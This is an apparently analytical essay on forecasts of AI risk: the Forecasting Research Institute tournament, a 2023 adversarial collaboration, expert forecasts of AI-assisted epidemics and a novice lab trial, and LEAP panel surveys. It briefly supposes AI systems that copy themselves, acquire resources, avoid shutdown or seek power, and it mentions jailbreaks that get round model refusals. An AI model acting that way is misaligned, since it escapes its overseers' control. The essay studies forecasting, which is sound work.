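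That pattern has another possible explanation. Two people who agree about what AI will do in the next three years can still disagree about what happens once machines far surpass us, for instance whether such machines would have dangerous goals. Their long-run forecasts would then be far apart even if both had weighed the arguments fairly. The evidence also concerns only the worried side, and sceptics could just as easily have been looking for reasons to keep believing that the world changes slowly.

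Several participants blamed the format when they discussed the results in comments on the institute's announcement. One recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single forecast and often waiting more than a week for a response, by which time they had forgotten the details. They described their teammates as "a dozen of mostly anonymous usernames" whose notes seemed hasty. Another said they had never had a good exchange of views in a comment thread and wished there had been calls. A third thought the strong team identities might have made people stubborn.

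The writer Scott Alexander suggested that many participants hadn't seen the arguments about AI extinction before, and that a couple of months wasn't long enough to absorb them while also working on a dozen other questions. If he is right, or if the format was the problem, more time and better conversation should bring the groups closer together. The institute tested this in 2023 with a smaller study.

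### Twenty-two people and one disagreement

In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. They recruited 11 AI risk sceptics (nine superforecasters and two domain experts) and 11 concerned experts recommended by people in the effective altruism community and staff of Open Philanthropy, which funded the study. For eight weeks in April and May 2023, the participants read, wrote and talked to each other, this time on video calls as well as online. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31.

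The question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant human extinction or a collapse that kept the population below a million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years.

| | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Median of the concerned group | 25% | 20% |
| Median of the sceptical group | 0.10% | 0.12% |

The concerned group's forecast moved by five points, only partly because of the debate. Six members lowered their forecasts, and three of them said they did so because politicians and the public were paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. Each group could summarize the other's arguments well. Rosenberg and colleagues seem right to call this moderate evidence against the idea that the disagreement persists because people haven't engaged with each other. The study was small, and the researchers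 chose participants who strongly disagreed, so it can't show how undecided people would respond to the same eight weeks of debate.

### Looking for a question that would settle it

Since argument had failed, the participants looked for cruxes, which are questions, usually resolving by 2030, whose answers would change someone's forecast for 2100. They proposed candidates and estimated how likely the answer to each was to be yes. They then forecast the probability of catastrophe twice, once assuming a yes and once assuming a no. The researchers used these forecasts to calculate how much the answer would be expected to change one person's belief and how much it would be expected to narrow or widen the gap between two people's beliefs.

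For at least half of each group, at least one question was at least 5–10% as informative as knowing whether the catastrophe would happen. Forecasting Research Institute staff illustrate this with two hypothetical people. A concerned participant puts the risk at 25%, and her crux has a 20% chance of coming true. Her forecast would fall to 6.2% if it did and rise to 29.7% if it did not. A sceptic puts the risk at 1% and has a different crux, also with a 20% chance of coming true. His forecast would rise to 3.37% if it did and fall to 0.41% if it did not. Under the log score, learning the answers would remove about 5% of her uncertainty and about 9% of his.

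The two groups generally had different cruxes. Concerned participants would learn most from progress in alignment research, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Sceptics would learn most from new lethal technologies or from AIs caught seeking power in harmful ways. Near-term economic effects, though widely discussed, mattered little to either group, as did many measures of AI capability. The one informative question the groups shared was whether their own peers would become more or less worried over time.

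The best question for narrowing the gap was whether METR or a similar group would find before 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. METR, then called ARC Evals, tests AI models for dangerous abilities. The sceptics distrusted theory but said that they would respond to demonstrations, so a yes would make them more worried. The concerned would be reassured by a no, because years of progress would have passed without these abilities appearing. But for the median pair of opponents, learning the answer was expected to narrow the gap only from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%.

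This follows partly from the rule that a forecast should equal the average of its possible future values. Imagine a worried forecaster at 20% and a sceptic at 1%, who agree that a crux has a 50% chance of coming true. A yes would take them to 30% and 1.5%, and a no to 10% and 0.5%. The gap would become 28.5 or 9.5 points, which averages 19, exactly the gap they have now. As long as the worried forecaster stays above the sceptic, no question whose chances they agree on can be expected to bring them together. They need one that they expect to turn out differently, as in this invented case:

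| | Worried forecaster | Sceptic | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a yes | 80% | 10% | |
| Forecast today | 20% | 1% | 19 |
| Forecast after a yes | 23% | 5.5% | 17.5 |
| Forecast after a no | 8% | 0.5% | 7.5 |

Now either answer narrows the gap, because it surprises one of them. But the two camps in the tournament often agreed about near-term AI, so there were few such questions to find. The institute similarly argues that if a single question could be expected to remove much of a disagreement, the two sides would probably already disagree less.

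The groups differed far more about the period after 2030, although they gave similar odds that AI would surpass people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100. The median probability was 90% among sceptics and 88% among the concerned. The concerned group's median forecast for the year AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. Some sceptics thought that a long tail of tasks would still need people, or that AI would need strong physical abilities as well as mental ones to do severe damage.

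The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group a 40% chance, that AI would cause at least one of several very bad outcomes within the next thousand years, including extinction, the loss of half the population and very low human well-being. This question was much broader than the one about 2100. Several sceptics found even their own low forecasts for this century uncomfortably high, and one saw no reason for policy to differ between a 1% and a 25% chance of most of humanity dying.

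They also reasoned from different precedents. Sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while concerned participants started from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. Both precedents are real, and no benchmark result due by 2030 could show which is the better guide to AI.

### What the first 38 outcomes showed

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the results, which show that both groups had underestimated AI. Participants had stopped revising their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT.

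| What AI achieved | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from experts |
|---|---|---|
| The actual top score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| The actual top score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| The actual top score on QuALITY (comprehension of long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
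| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts gave each of these four outcomes two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. The four ratios multiply to about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour, but multiplying them assumes that the outcomes are independent tests. All four reflect the same surprise, that language models improved faster than people expected, so the evidence is much weaker than 65 to 1.

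In climate technology, by contrast, both groups overestimated progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. The experts expected faster technical change than the superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. The AI results alone are therefore weak evidence that specialists forecast technology better.

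Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, small enough to be due to chance. Both groups did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, whose average score would have put them at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament.

Individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. Many of the questions concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, which suited these rules. The median of everyone's forecasts was more accurate than the typical individual by about one standard deviation. Weak evidence suggests that this median beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat trend extrapolation.

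The institute then compared each participant's short-run accuracy with their view of the risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The most accurate quarter of participants did not systematically think the risks were higher or lower than other participants did.

This gives little reason to revise the forecasts for 2100. It removes one argument for the lower figures, that superforecasters' record makes them more trustworthy on this subject, because they were no more accurate than the experts on these questions. But it doesn't support the higher figures or prove that short-run skill is irrelevant. If participants differed little in skill, or if 38 questions measured their skill poorly, the correlation would be near zero even if better short-run forecasters also predicted the long run more accurately.

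Errors in the AI forecasts may matter more than the overall scores, because someone who expected slow progress may have given a low risk for that reason. After the tournament, the institute asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI cheap and capable enough to substitute fully for human labour, would arrive by 2070. Under that assumption, the superforecasters who answered gave a median chance of extinction by 2100 of 1%, compared with 0.225% for extinction from AI without it. The experts' median rose from 2% to 6%. So if superforecasters became convinced that such AI was coming, they would have to raise their estimate several times over to be consistent with their answers, but it would still be well below the experts'.

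Even that increase is uncertain. The follow-up question, as Hadshar quotes it, is about the probability of "human extinction" and doesn't mention AI as the cause. Superforecasters had already put extinction from all causes by 2100 at 1%. If they took the question literally, their estimate may not have risen at all when they assumed that AGI would arrive.

The next large group of tournament questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. Most of the crux questions from the 2023 study also run until 2030. The accuracy results don't settle any of the cruxes, because they cover only the tournament's own questions. The METR question, like any question about whether something will happen by a deadline, can resolve early only if the answer is yes. A count of the answers before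 2030 will therefore overrepresent results that would worry the sceptics and underrepresent those that would reassure the concerned.

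## Forecasts of AI-assisted epidemics before and after a laboratory trial

It is too early to check whether the participants in the 2023 study will change their minds about AI risk as they said they would, but forecasts of AI-assisted epidemics allow an earlier check. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* gives experts' estimates of the risk if AI reached certain abilities, and within months a model turned out to have one of those abilities. The institute later asked another group to predict the result of a laboratory trial of AI assistance, and to estimate the risk again after learning it.

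### The risk if AI matched a team of virologists

The institute surveyed 46 experts and 22 superforecasters between December 2024 and February 2025, according to TIME. The experts included molecular biologists from leading laboratories and researchers at think tanks, and 59% of them had expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. Respondents estimated the probability that people would cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000, then re-estimated it under 13 scenarios, in each of which AI had reached a particular ability.

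One scenario used the Virology Capabilities Test, in which test-takers read about an experiment that has gone wrong and identify the most likely problem. TIME's *AI Bests Virus Experts, Raising Biohazard Fears* reports that virologists with doctorates averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, while OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%. The scenario required AI to match the best of five teams, which is harder than beating individual virologists.

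| What the experts assumed | Median expert's risk for 2028 |
|---|---|
| Nothing in particular | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best team on the virology test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, but with safeguards | 0.4% |

Under the safeguards, AI companies would keep their leading models' weights private and protect the models against jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting around a model's refusals. Major economies would also require companies that make DNA to order to screen their customers and orders. The superforecasters' estimates for the AI scenarios were similar to the experts'.

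Oddly, the median expert forecast a slightly higher risk given success on the test (1.5%) than given a world in which half of all non-experts could make influenza virus (1.25%). The difference may be noise, but the experts seem to have treated success on the test as strong evidence of practical danger.

*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports that the median survey respondent expected AI to match the best team of virologists only after 2030. When the researchers followed up by comparing models with teams of virologists, they found that o3 had already reached this threshold as of April 2025. The tournament's participants had also underestimated AI's test scores.

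TIME ran the story under the headline "Today's AI Could Make Pandemics 5 Times More Likely, Experts Predict". In the print edition, Perrigo (2025) wrote in *In the Loop* that such pandemics could be five times more likely than a year earlier. The experts had made neither prediction. They had given a figure for a hypothetical situation that most of them thought was years away, and the headline is justified only if they would keep that figure after learning that the situation was real. TIME reported that the institute planned to survey the same experts again to find out.

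### What 0.3% and 1.5% imply together

The experts' two figures limit how likely they can have thought the scenario was. The institute asked them to imagine that AI had passed the test in the first quarter of 2026. If p is the probability of that, and r is the risk of an epidemic otherwise, a coherent expert with the median figures must satisfy

0.3% = p × 1.5% + (1 − p) × r.

Since r, the risk if AI doesn't pass the test, can't be negative, p is at most 0.3/1.5, or 20%. It is that high only if r is zero. If r is 0.2%, p is about 8%.

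You would expect a figure that low from someone who thought AI would pass after 2030. So the experts were wrong about the speed of AI progress, but their forecasts of the risk were consistent with what they believed about it.

The 20% limit applies to an individual, and medians need not obey it, because the middle answer to each question can come from a different person. Here are three invented experts, each of whom is coherent:

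| | Chance that AI passes | Risk if it passes | Risk if it does not | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 50% | 0.4% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Expert B | 50% | 1.5% | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| Expert C | 5% | 2% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Median | 50% | 1.5% | 0.1% | 0.3% |

The group's medians are 0.3% and 1.5%, as in the real survey, but its median estimate of the chance that AI passes is 50%. Checking whether the real experts were coherent would require their individual answers.

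### A trial that forecasters could predict

Active Site, a nonprofit that measures AI's abilities in biology, ran a randomised trial to test whether AI systems can help beginners in a laboratory, which high scores on written tests don't show. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) describe the trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks to attempt a series of tasks. Three core tasks together represented the work of making a virus. They randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models of summer 2025, without the usual safety filters. Nobody taught the participants how to do the tasks, and the scientists who assessed the results did not know who had used AI.

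Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it.

Before the results came in, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict them. Parry, Williams and colleagues report these predictions in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The table also gives the success rates that Hong and colleagues assumed when deciding how many people to recruit.

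| | Success without AI | Success with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| The trial's planners | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The median biosecurity expert was between the superforecasters and the virologists on both questions.

The forecasters overestimated how many novices would succeed. At the forecast rate of 27%, about 21 people in the AI group would have completed the core tasks, but only four did. The forecasters were less clearly wrong about how much AI helps in relative terms. Their medians imply that AI would multiply the success rate by 2.25. The multiple estimated from the trial was 0.79, but with so few successes the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.24 to 2.62, which includes the forecasters' figure. Hong and colleagues calculate that, because success was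 so rare, their trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

Other measures in the trial suggest that AI helped a little. The AI group got further at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. On the easiest core task, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the others. When Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks after the trial, they estimated that AI multiplies success at a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The main result therefore doesn't show that AI made no difference, and Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* claims only some confidence that there was no large effect.

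### Virologists made the least accurate forecasts

The superforecasters came closest to the actual success rates, and the virologists, who know the work best, were furthest off. The virologists expected 30% of novices to succeed even without AI, more than four times the actual share. People who have done a procedure for years may forget how hard it was to learn. The trial's planners, who had consulted experts and run a pilot, also expected far more people to succeed than did.

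The virologists overestimated how often beginners would succeed, but they predicted the relative effect of AI better than the superforecasters did. They expected AI to raise the success rate from 30% to 40%, or by a factor of about 1.3, which is close to what Hong and colleagues estimated for the core tasks in their later analysis. The superforecasters' figures imply a doubling.

Parry and colleagues warn that the groups were small and that none of the differences between them was statistically significant. In more than 75% of resamples of their data, the superforecasters came out lowest and the virologists highest, so this order is likely but far from certain. All the forecasts are also about one experiment.

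The trial also allows a small test of whether accurate forecasters forecast less risk. Parry and colleagues scored all the forecasters on 12 questions about the trial and selected the top 15, ten superforecasters and five biosecurity experts. In the first survey, this group's median forecast for the risk of a major outbreak was 0.18%, compared with 0.3% for all the forecasters. The difference is small for a sample of 15, given that the middle half of all the forecasts ranged from 0.005% to 1%.

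### How the result changed forecasts of the risk

Three months after the first survey, the institute told the forecasters the result and asked them again to estimate the risk for 2028. Of the 65 who replied, 26 lowered their estimates, 30 kept them the same and nine raised them. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

The change in the median is weak evidence that forecasts shifted. Parry and colleagues give 0.3% in their main text as the first survey's median for all 77 forecasters, but a footnote implies that it was 0.2%, and that 0.3% applies only to the 65 who answered both surveys. If the footnote is right, leaving out 12 people changes the median as much as the trial did. The individual changes are stronger evidence, because if the 35 people who changed their forecasts had been equally likely to raise or lower them, a split as uneven as 26 to nine would happen less than 1% of the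 time.

The trial may not have caused all of these changes. The institute also showed the forecasters one another's estimates, and some may have deferred to the group, since their second forecasts were much closer together than their first.

Forecasters had good reasons to change their estimates only modestly after such a surprising result. The forecasting question covers accidental releases as well as attacks, including attacks by trained biologists, whose abilities the trial did not measure. The organisers supplied the laboratory and materials that a real attacker would have to obtain. The participants used models from mid-2025, while the forecasts are for 2028. A forecaster who attributes only a third of the risk to novices with AI, and who halves that part after reading the result, should lower a 0.3% estimate to 0.25%.

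In an account published by METR (2026), one of the trial's co-authors says the result led several people to lower their estimates of current risk somewhat. He also thinks the trial was useful because it established how well novices do without AI, which had been a major point of disagreement. But he warns that such trials could underestimate what AI can do outside them, for instance because participants are slow to learn how to use it. In this trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a model can often diagnose a problem from a photograph.

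### Forecasts for imaginary future trials

The institute also asked the forecasters to imagine that someone repeated the trial in 2026 with newer models, and to estimate the risk given various results.

| Imagined success rate with AI | Median risk of a major outbreak |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.3% |
| 25% | 0.7% |
| 50% | 1.3% |

In the 25% case, the forecasters were told to assume that 5% of people without AI would succeed. So a fivefold advantage from AI roughly doubled their median estimate of the risk. They evidently thought that the trial measured something relevant to epidemics, but that much of the risk depended on other things.

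In these answers, the forecasters said in advance what each result would mean, which makes it harder to explain away an unwelcome one. If 25% of the AI group succeeded in a future trial, the median forecaster should roughly double her estimate unless she can point to other news that lowered the risk.

The forecasters don't expect such a result soon. After learning what happened in 2025, they gave a median forecast of 7% success with AI if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11% if it were repeated in 2030. Both figures are below the median of 27% they had forecast for the 2025 models before they knew the result.

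This looks like a large reaction to four successes among 77 people. By the usual calculation, that result is compatible with a true success rate of about 2% to 13%. The 11% forecast for 2030 is within that range, so it is consistent with no improvement in five years.

There are also reasons to think newer models would help more. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that the latest models score between 55% and 61% on the virology test, well above o3's 43.8%. Wrong answers from the models were one obstacle in the trial. An analysis of the participants' chats by SecureBio and the think tank RAND, summarised by Homeland Security News Wire, found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice. Better models should help if bad advice held people back, but they would help less if beginners mainly lacked manual skill or didn't know what to ask. Hong and colleagues found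 some support for the second explanation on the easiest core task, where people who used AI more did not succeed more often. Both groups also rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model.

### Why the baseline was still 0.3%

The 77 forecasters gave their first estimates after Active Site approached the institute in August 2025, at least four months after o3 had matched the best team of virologists. Their median was again 0.3%, although the experts in the earlier survey had estimated that a result like o3's would raise the risk for 2028 to about 1.5%. o3's result also came almost a year earlier than the scenario required, which left more time for further progress and might have justified an even higher figure.

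The two surveys had different participants, though some people may have taken part in both. The second group included more superforecasters and a separate set of virologists. The larger share of superforecasters doesn't obviously explain the result, because superforecasters in the earlier survey had broadly agreed with the experts about the effect of AI. But in the second survey, a forecaster at the 75th percentile gave a risk 200 times as high as one at the 25th, and with answers so spread out, two groups could easily have the same median by coincidence, even if one had been more worried to begin with.

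The wording also changed, which makes the repeated 0.3% harder to explain. The earlier question covered only outbreaks that caused more than 100,000 deaths, while the later one also covered outbreaks that did at least $1 trillion in damage. Broadening the question cannot lower the probability, so the same person should have given the later one at least as high a figure.

Other news may have offset the news about the test, but it would have had to cut the estimated risk by four fifths to bring 1.5% back to 0.3%. The most plausible such news is about safeguards, which the experts had thought could undo most of the increase from AI. The Hindustan Times notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all strengthened their precautions in 2025. But when the experts lowered their estimate to 0.4%, they assumed that the law would also require checks on DNA orders and that model weights would be kept private.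 TIME reported in July 2025 that the law did not require such checks, and companies were still releasing models that anyone could download. The safeguards in place in late 2025 were therefore much weaker than those the experts had assumed.

Forecasters may also have come to doubt, with good reason, that passing the virology test is strong evidence of danger. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of its own model, says the test measures relevant knowledge "rather than end-to-end biological misuse capability". Hong and colleagues point out that experts write such questions in technical language, while a beginner may not know what to ask or be able to spot a wrong answer. An expert who had assumed that any AI able to pass the test could also guide a beginner through the work could reasonably lower her estimate on learning that some cannot.

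A comparison of the two surveys fits this explanation. The earlier experts put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, and the later forecasters put it at 1.3% if half of the novices with AI completed the trial's core tasks. The conditions aren't identical, but most of the later forecasters thought success at the tasks would be strongly correlated with the ability to make influenza virus. The two groups apparently agreed about how dangerous it would be for AI to give novices practical skills, but they may have disagreed about whether a test score was a sign of those skills.

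But the timing suggests that doubt about the test isn't the whole explanation. The 77 forecasters gave their 0.3% before they knew the trial's result, and their median forecasts at the time implied that AI would more than double novices' success. So they can't have been very sceptical that AI was useful in a laboratory.

The remaining possibility is that people revise their forecasts less than their conditional answers imply. The second survey has some evidence of this within a single group. Before the result, the median forecaster expected 27% of the AI group to succeed in 2025. Asked to suppose that 25% succeeded in a 2026 trial, the median forecaster put the risk at 0.7%. Someone who gave both answers should already have had an overall estimate near 0.7%, but the median overall estimate was 0.3%.

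The mismatch could have innocent causes. The median answers may have come from different people, and the imagined trial had a lower success rate without AI than forecasters expected in the real one. If the 0.7% comes from the second survey, the forecasters had also learned by then that their 27% was far too high. But asking forecasters to imagine alarming progress in AI directs their attention to AI, and they may then give it more weight than when they simply estimate the risk of an epidemic. If so, the 1.5% in the earlier survey overstated how worried the experts would be when that progress came.

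The survey that the institute planned in 2025 could check this directly, because it would ask the people who gave the 1.5% figure. Any who still say 0.3% could explain whether they no longer trust the test, credit the new safeguards, or never really believed the higher figure.

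## The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

In June 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute began sending monthly questions about AI to a standing group called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The institute plans to run the panel for at least three years and repeat some questions. When the same people answer a question twice, a change in their forecasts can't be due to different people responding, as it can in the AI Impacts surveys.

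### Who is on the panel

According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the institute chose its 339 experts by looking for people policymakers would be likely to consult, such as highly cited computer scientists, economists who study new technology, technical staff at AI companies and researchers at think tanks. The panel also includes superforecasters and members of the US public.

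Each monthly survey, or wave, has a theme. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), on science and medicine, reports answers from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. Panelists see background data for each question and the rule the institute will use to resolve it, and they explain their forecasts in writing. In the first three waves, the median expert spent 44 minutes on a survey and the median superforecaster spent 90. The institute uses proper scoring rules to tie their pay to accuracy on questions that resolve soon enough.

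Most of the experts the institute set out to reach are not on the panel. Its full lists had 4,013 names, and 280 of those people, or 7%, had completed at least one survey when Murphy and colleagues wrote. The 339 presumably include people who joined on another panelist's recommendation. The institute weights the answers so that the respondents resemble the people on its original lists, and the weighting leaves its main conclusions unchanged. But weighting can correct only for characteristics the institute has recorded, so it can't correct for interest in AI, which is probably higher among people willing to forecast it every month than among most of their colleagues. The mix of professions seems to matter less, because computer scientists, economists, company staff and policy researchers gave similar forecasts.

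Murphy and colleagues expect panelists to compare their forecasts with other people's and, as questions resolve, to compare their accuracy too. This may make them better forecasters, but it is also a weakness of using a fixed panel, because some of their later revisions could come from being on the panel rather than from news about AI.

### The same question nine months apart

Wave 8, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, was the first to repeat a question. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* compares the answers with those from summer 2025.

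Panelists predicted how much AI will matter by 2040 on the forecaster Nate Silver's "Technological Richter Scale". Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, level 8 is one of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 is one of the millennium, such as agriculture. Level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. The scale measures importance, so a higher level isn't necessarily a more pessimistic forecast. Each panelist divides 100% probability among the levels, and the weighted average is that panelist's expected level.

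| Average expected level | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

Individual forecasts changed much more than these averages. Of the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, 74% stayed within one level of their first forecast, while 15% (about 40 people) went up by more than a level and 11% (about 29) went down by more than a level. If large changes were equally likely in either direction, a split at least this uneven would happen more than one time in five, so the rise in the averages probably came more from small increases by many people than from large changes.

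A survey with a new sample each year could have detected the small rise, but it would not have shown that about 69 people changed their answers a lot. Some of them may not have changed their minds, because people can answer a question this broad differently on different days. To measure how much their answers vary this way, the institute would have to ask the question again after a week or two.

The change looks bigger in modal forecasts. The share of matched experts who considered "technology of the century" the most likely level rose from 38% in 2025 to 53% in 2026. Among superforecasters, the most common choice moved from "technology of the decade" to "technology of the century". But a modal forecast can change by a whole level when the underlying probabilities barely change. For example, if a panelist goes from 36% for level 7 and 34% for level 8 to 34% and 36%, her modal forecast rises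 by one level, while her expected level rises by only 0.02.

### Near-term forecasts that events overtook

In the same wave, panelists forecast METR's time horizon, the length of software task an AI model can complete at a given success rate. METR measures length by the time a skilled person would need. At 80% success, the longest horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median forecasts for the end of 2026 were 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, with a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes.

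The median expert had expected the record to rise by 1.9 hours in about eight months, but it rose by 1.6 hours in 18 days. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the surprise, because the record rises when METR publishes a measurement, which can be well after a company has built the model.

The experts' longer-range forecast is harder to understand. A rise from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by the end of December implies a doubling about every seven months, and at that pace the record would pass eight hours in the autumn of 2027. Yet the median expert gave 2030 as the year by which an eight-hour horizon would be as likely as not. To fit both medians, growth would have to slow after 2026 to about one doubling every three years. Some experts may expect that slowdown, or the two medians may come from different people. The median superforecaster gave 2028, which requires a milder slowdown.

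In Wave 4, in late 2025, the median expert expected the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, matching the forecast for 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes that the median expert is "substantially underestimating" progress. A reader commenting on that article pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 had solved five and the best earlier models had solved three between them.

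The panel's median date for AGI, 2050, assumes that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median expert gave that an 80% chance. The Forecasting Research Institute defines AGI here as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. In a heading, the institute calls the result a median forecast that AGI will occur by 2050, but an expert with these answers would give AGI by 2050 only a 40% chance (0.8 × 50%). She would give 60% by 2065, so her unconditional median is between 2050 and 2065.

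### One disaster at 62% and another at 1%

Wave 9 ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026 and covered harm from AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports forecasts of whether an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median expert put the probability at 62%, the median superforecaster at 70% and the median member of the public at 35%. Experts and superforecasters gave a 50% chance that such an event, if it happens, will come by 2035 and a 25% chance that it will come by 2031. For the experts, this implies an overall probability of about 31% by 2035 and 16% by 2031.

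A single event is much more likely to qualify by causing fifty deaths than by causing $100 billion in damage. One airliner crash caused by an AI system would be enough to meet the threshold for deaths. By comparison, the FBI counted nearly $21 billion in losses from cybercrime in 2025, and even under rapid AI progress the median expert expects it to count only $70 billion in 2031. Panelists most often expected the cause to be either an error that AI introduces into critical infrastructure or a cyberattack.

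The institute also asked about a global catastrophe that AI causes directly. It usually defines a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 10% of the population, which is about 16 million times as many deaths as the smaller event requires. Panelists answered under different assumptions about AI in 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid scenario, it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical work.

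| AI catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress | Ratio | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 12.5 | 0.92 |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% | 5 | 4 |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% | 5 | 8 |

The panel's experts think a deadly or very costly AI disaster is more likely than not by 2050. In the same three weeks, the same people put the chance of an AI catastrophe by then at 1% if progress is slow. A newspaper could accurately report either forecast alone, and its choice would give readers very different ideas of how worried the panel is. Neither figure gives the chance of an event that kills ten thousand people or a million.

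The threshold also affects which group looks more worried. Superforecasters gave the smaller event a higher probability than experts did, whereas in the 2022 tournament they gave AI catastrophe a much lower probability than experts did. That would make sense if superforecasters mainly doubt that a serious accident would grow into one that kills hundreds of millions. Some panelists explained their forecasts this way, arguing that smaller disasters would probably prompt governments to impose safeguards first.

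The Forecasting Research Institute summarises the catastrophe forecasts as a "roughly 5x increase" in risk under rapid progress compared with slow progress. That is right for 2050 and 2100, but the ratio for 2030 is about 12, even though the increase in percentage points is smallest that year. The 2030 ratio is also sensitive to small changes in the slow-progress median. If that median had been 0.2%, a difference that few people could justify from evidence, the ratio would have been 5.

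Panelists gave conditional forecasts, so the ratio doesn't mean that slowing AI down would cut the risk to a fifth. A world in which AI progresses rapidly may differ in other ways, such as in how hard companies and countries are racing each other. Panelists did think speed itself was part of the danger, because it leaves less time for laws and institutions to adapt.

For each respondent, the institute also divided the risk of AI catastrophe this century by the risk of catastrophe from any cause. The median share was 67% under rapid progress and about 30% under slow progress. The median total risk under rapid progress was 15%, which leaves about 5 percentage points for causes other than AI. If the 2% risk from AI under slow progress is 30% of the total, the total is nearly 7%, which also leaves about 5 points. Medians don't have to add up like this, but the figures suggest that panelists see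 rapid AI mostly as a danger on top of the others. Several disagreed, writing that AI is becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that it is hard to imagine one without it.

In Wave 10, from 16 June to 7 July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about benefits under the same two kinds of progress. *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that the median expert expects US life expectancy in 2100 to be 95 with rapid progress and 85 with slow progress. Experts also expect 500,000 deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 with rapid progress and 1.65 million with slow progress. These figures are consistent with a 10% chance of catastrophe by 2100, because an expert can expect people to live to 95 in the typical rapid-progress world and still think that one such world in ten suffers a catastrophe.

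Wording mattered as much for a Wave 9 question about government action. Experts and superforecasters gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. This didn't settle the question, because Anthropic had already released them. Someone who forecast early government intervention was arguably right about the politics, although the kind of restriction the question describes has not yet happened.

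### How slow is "slow"?

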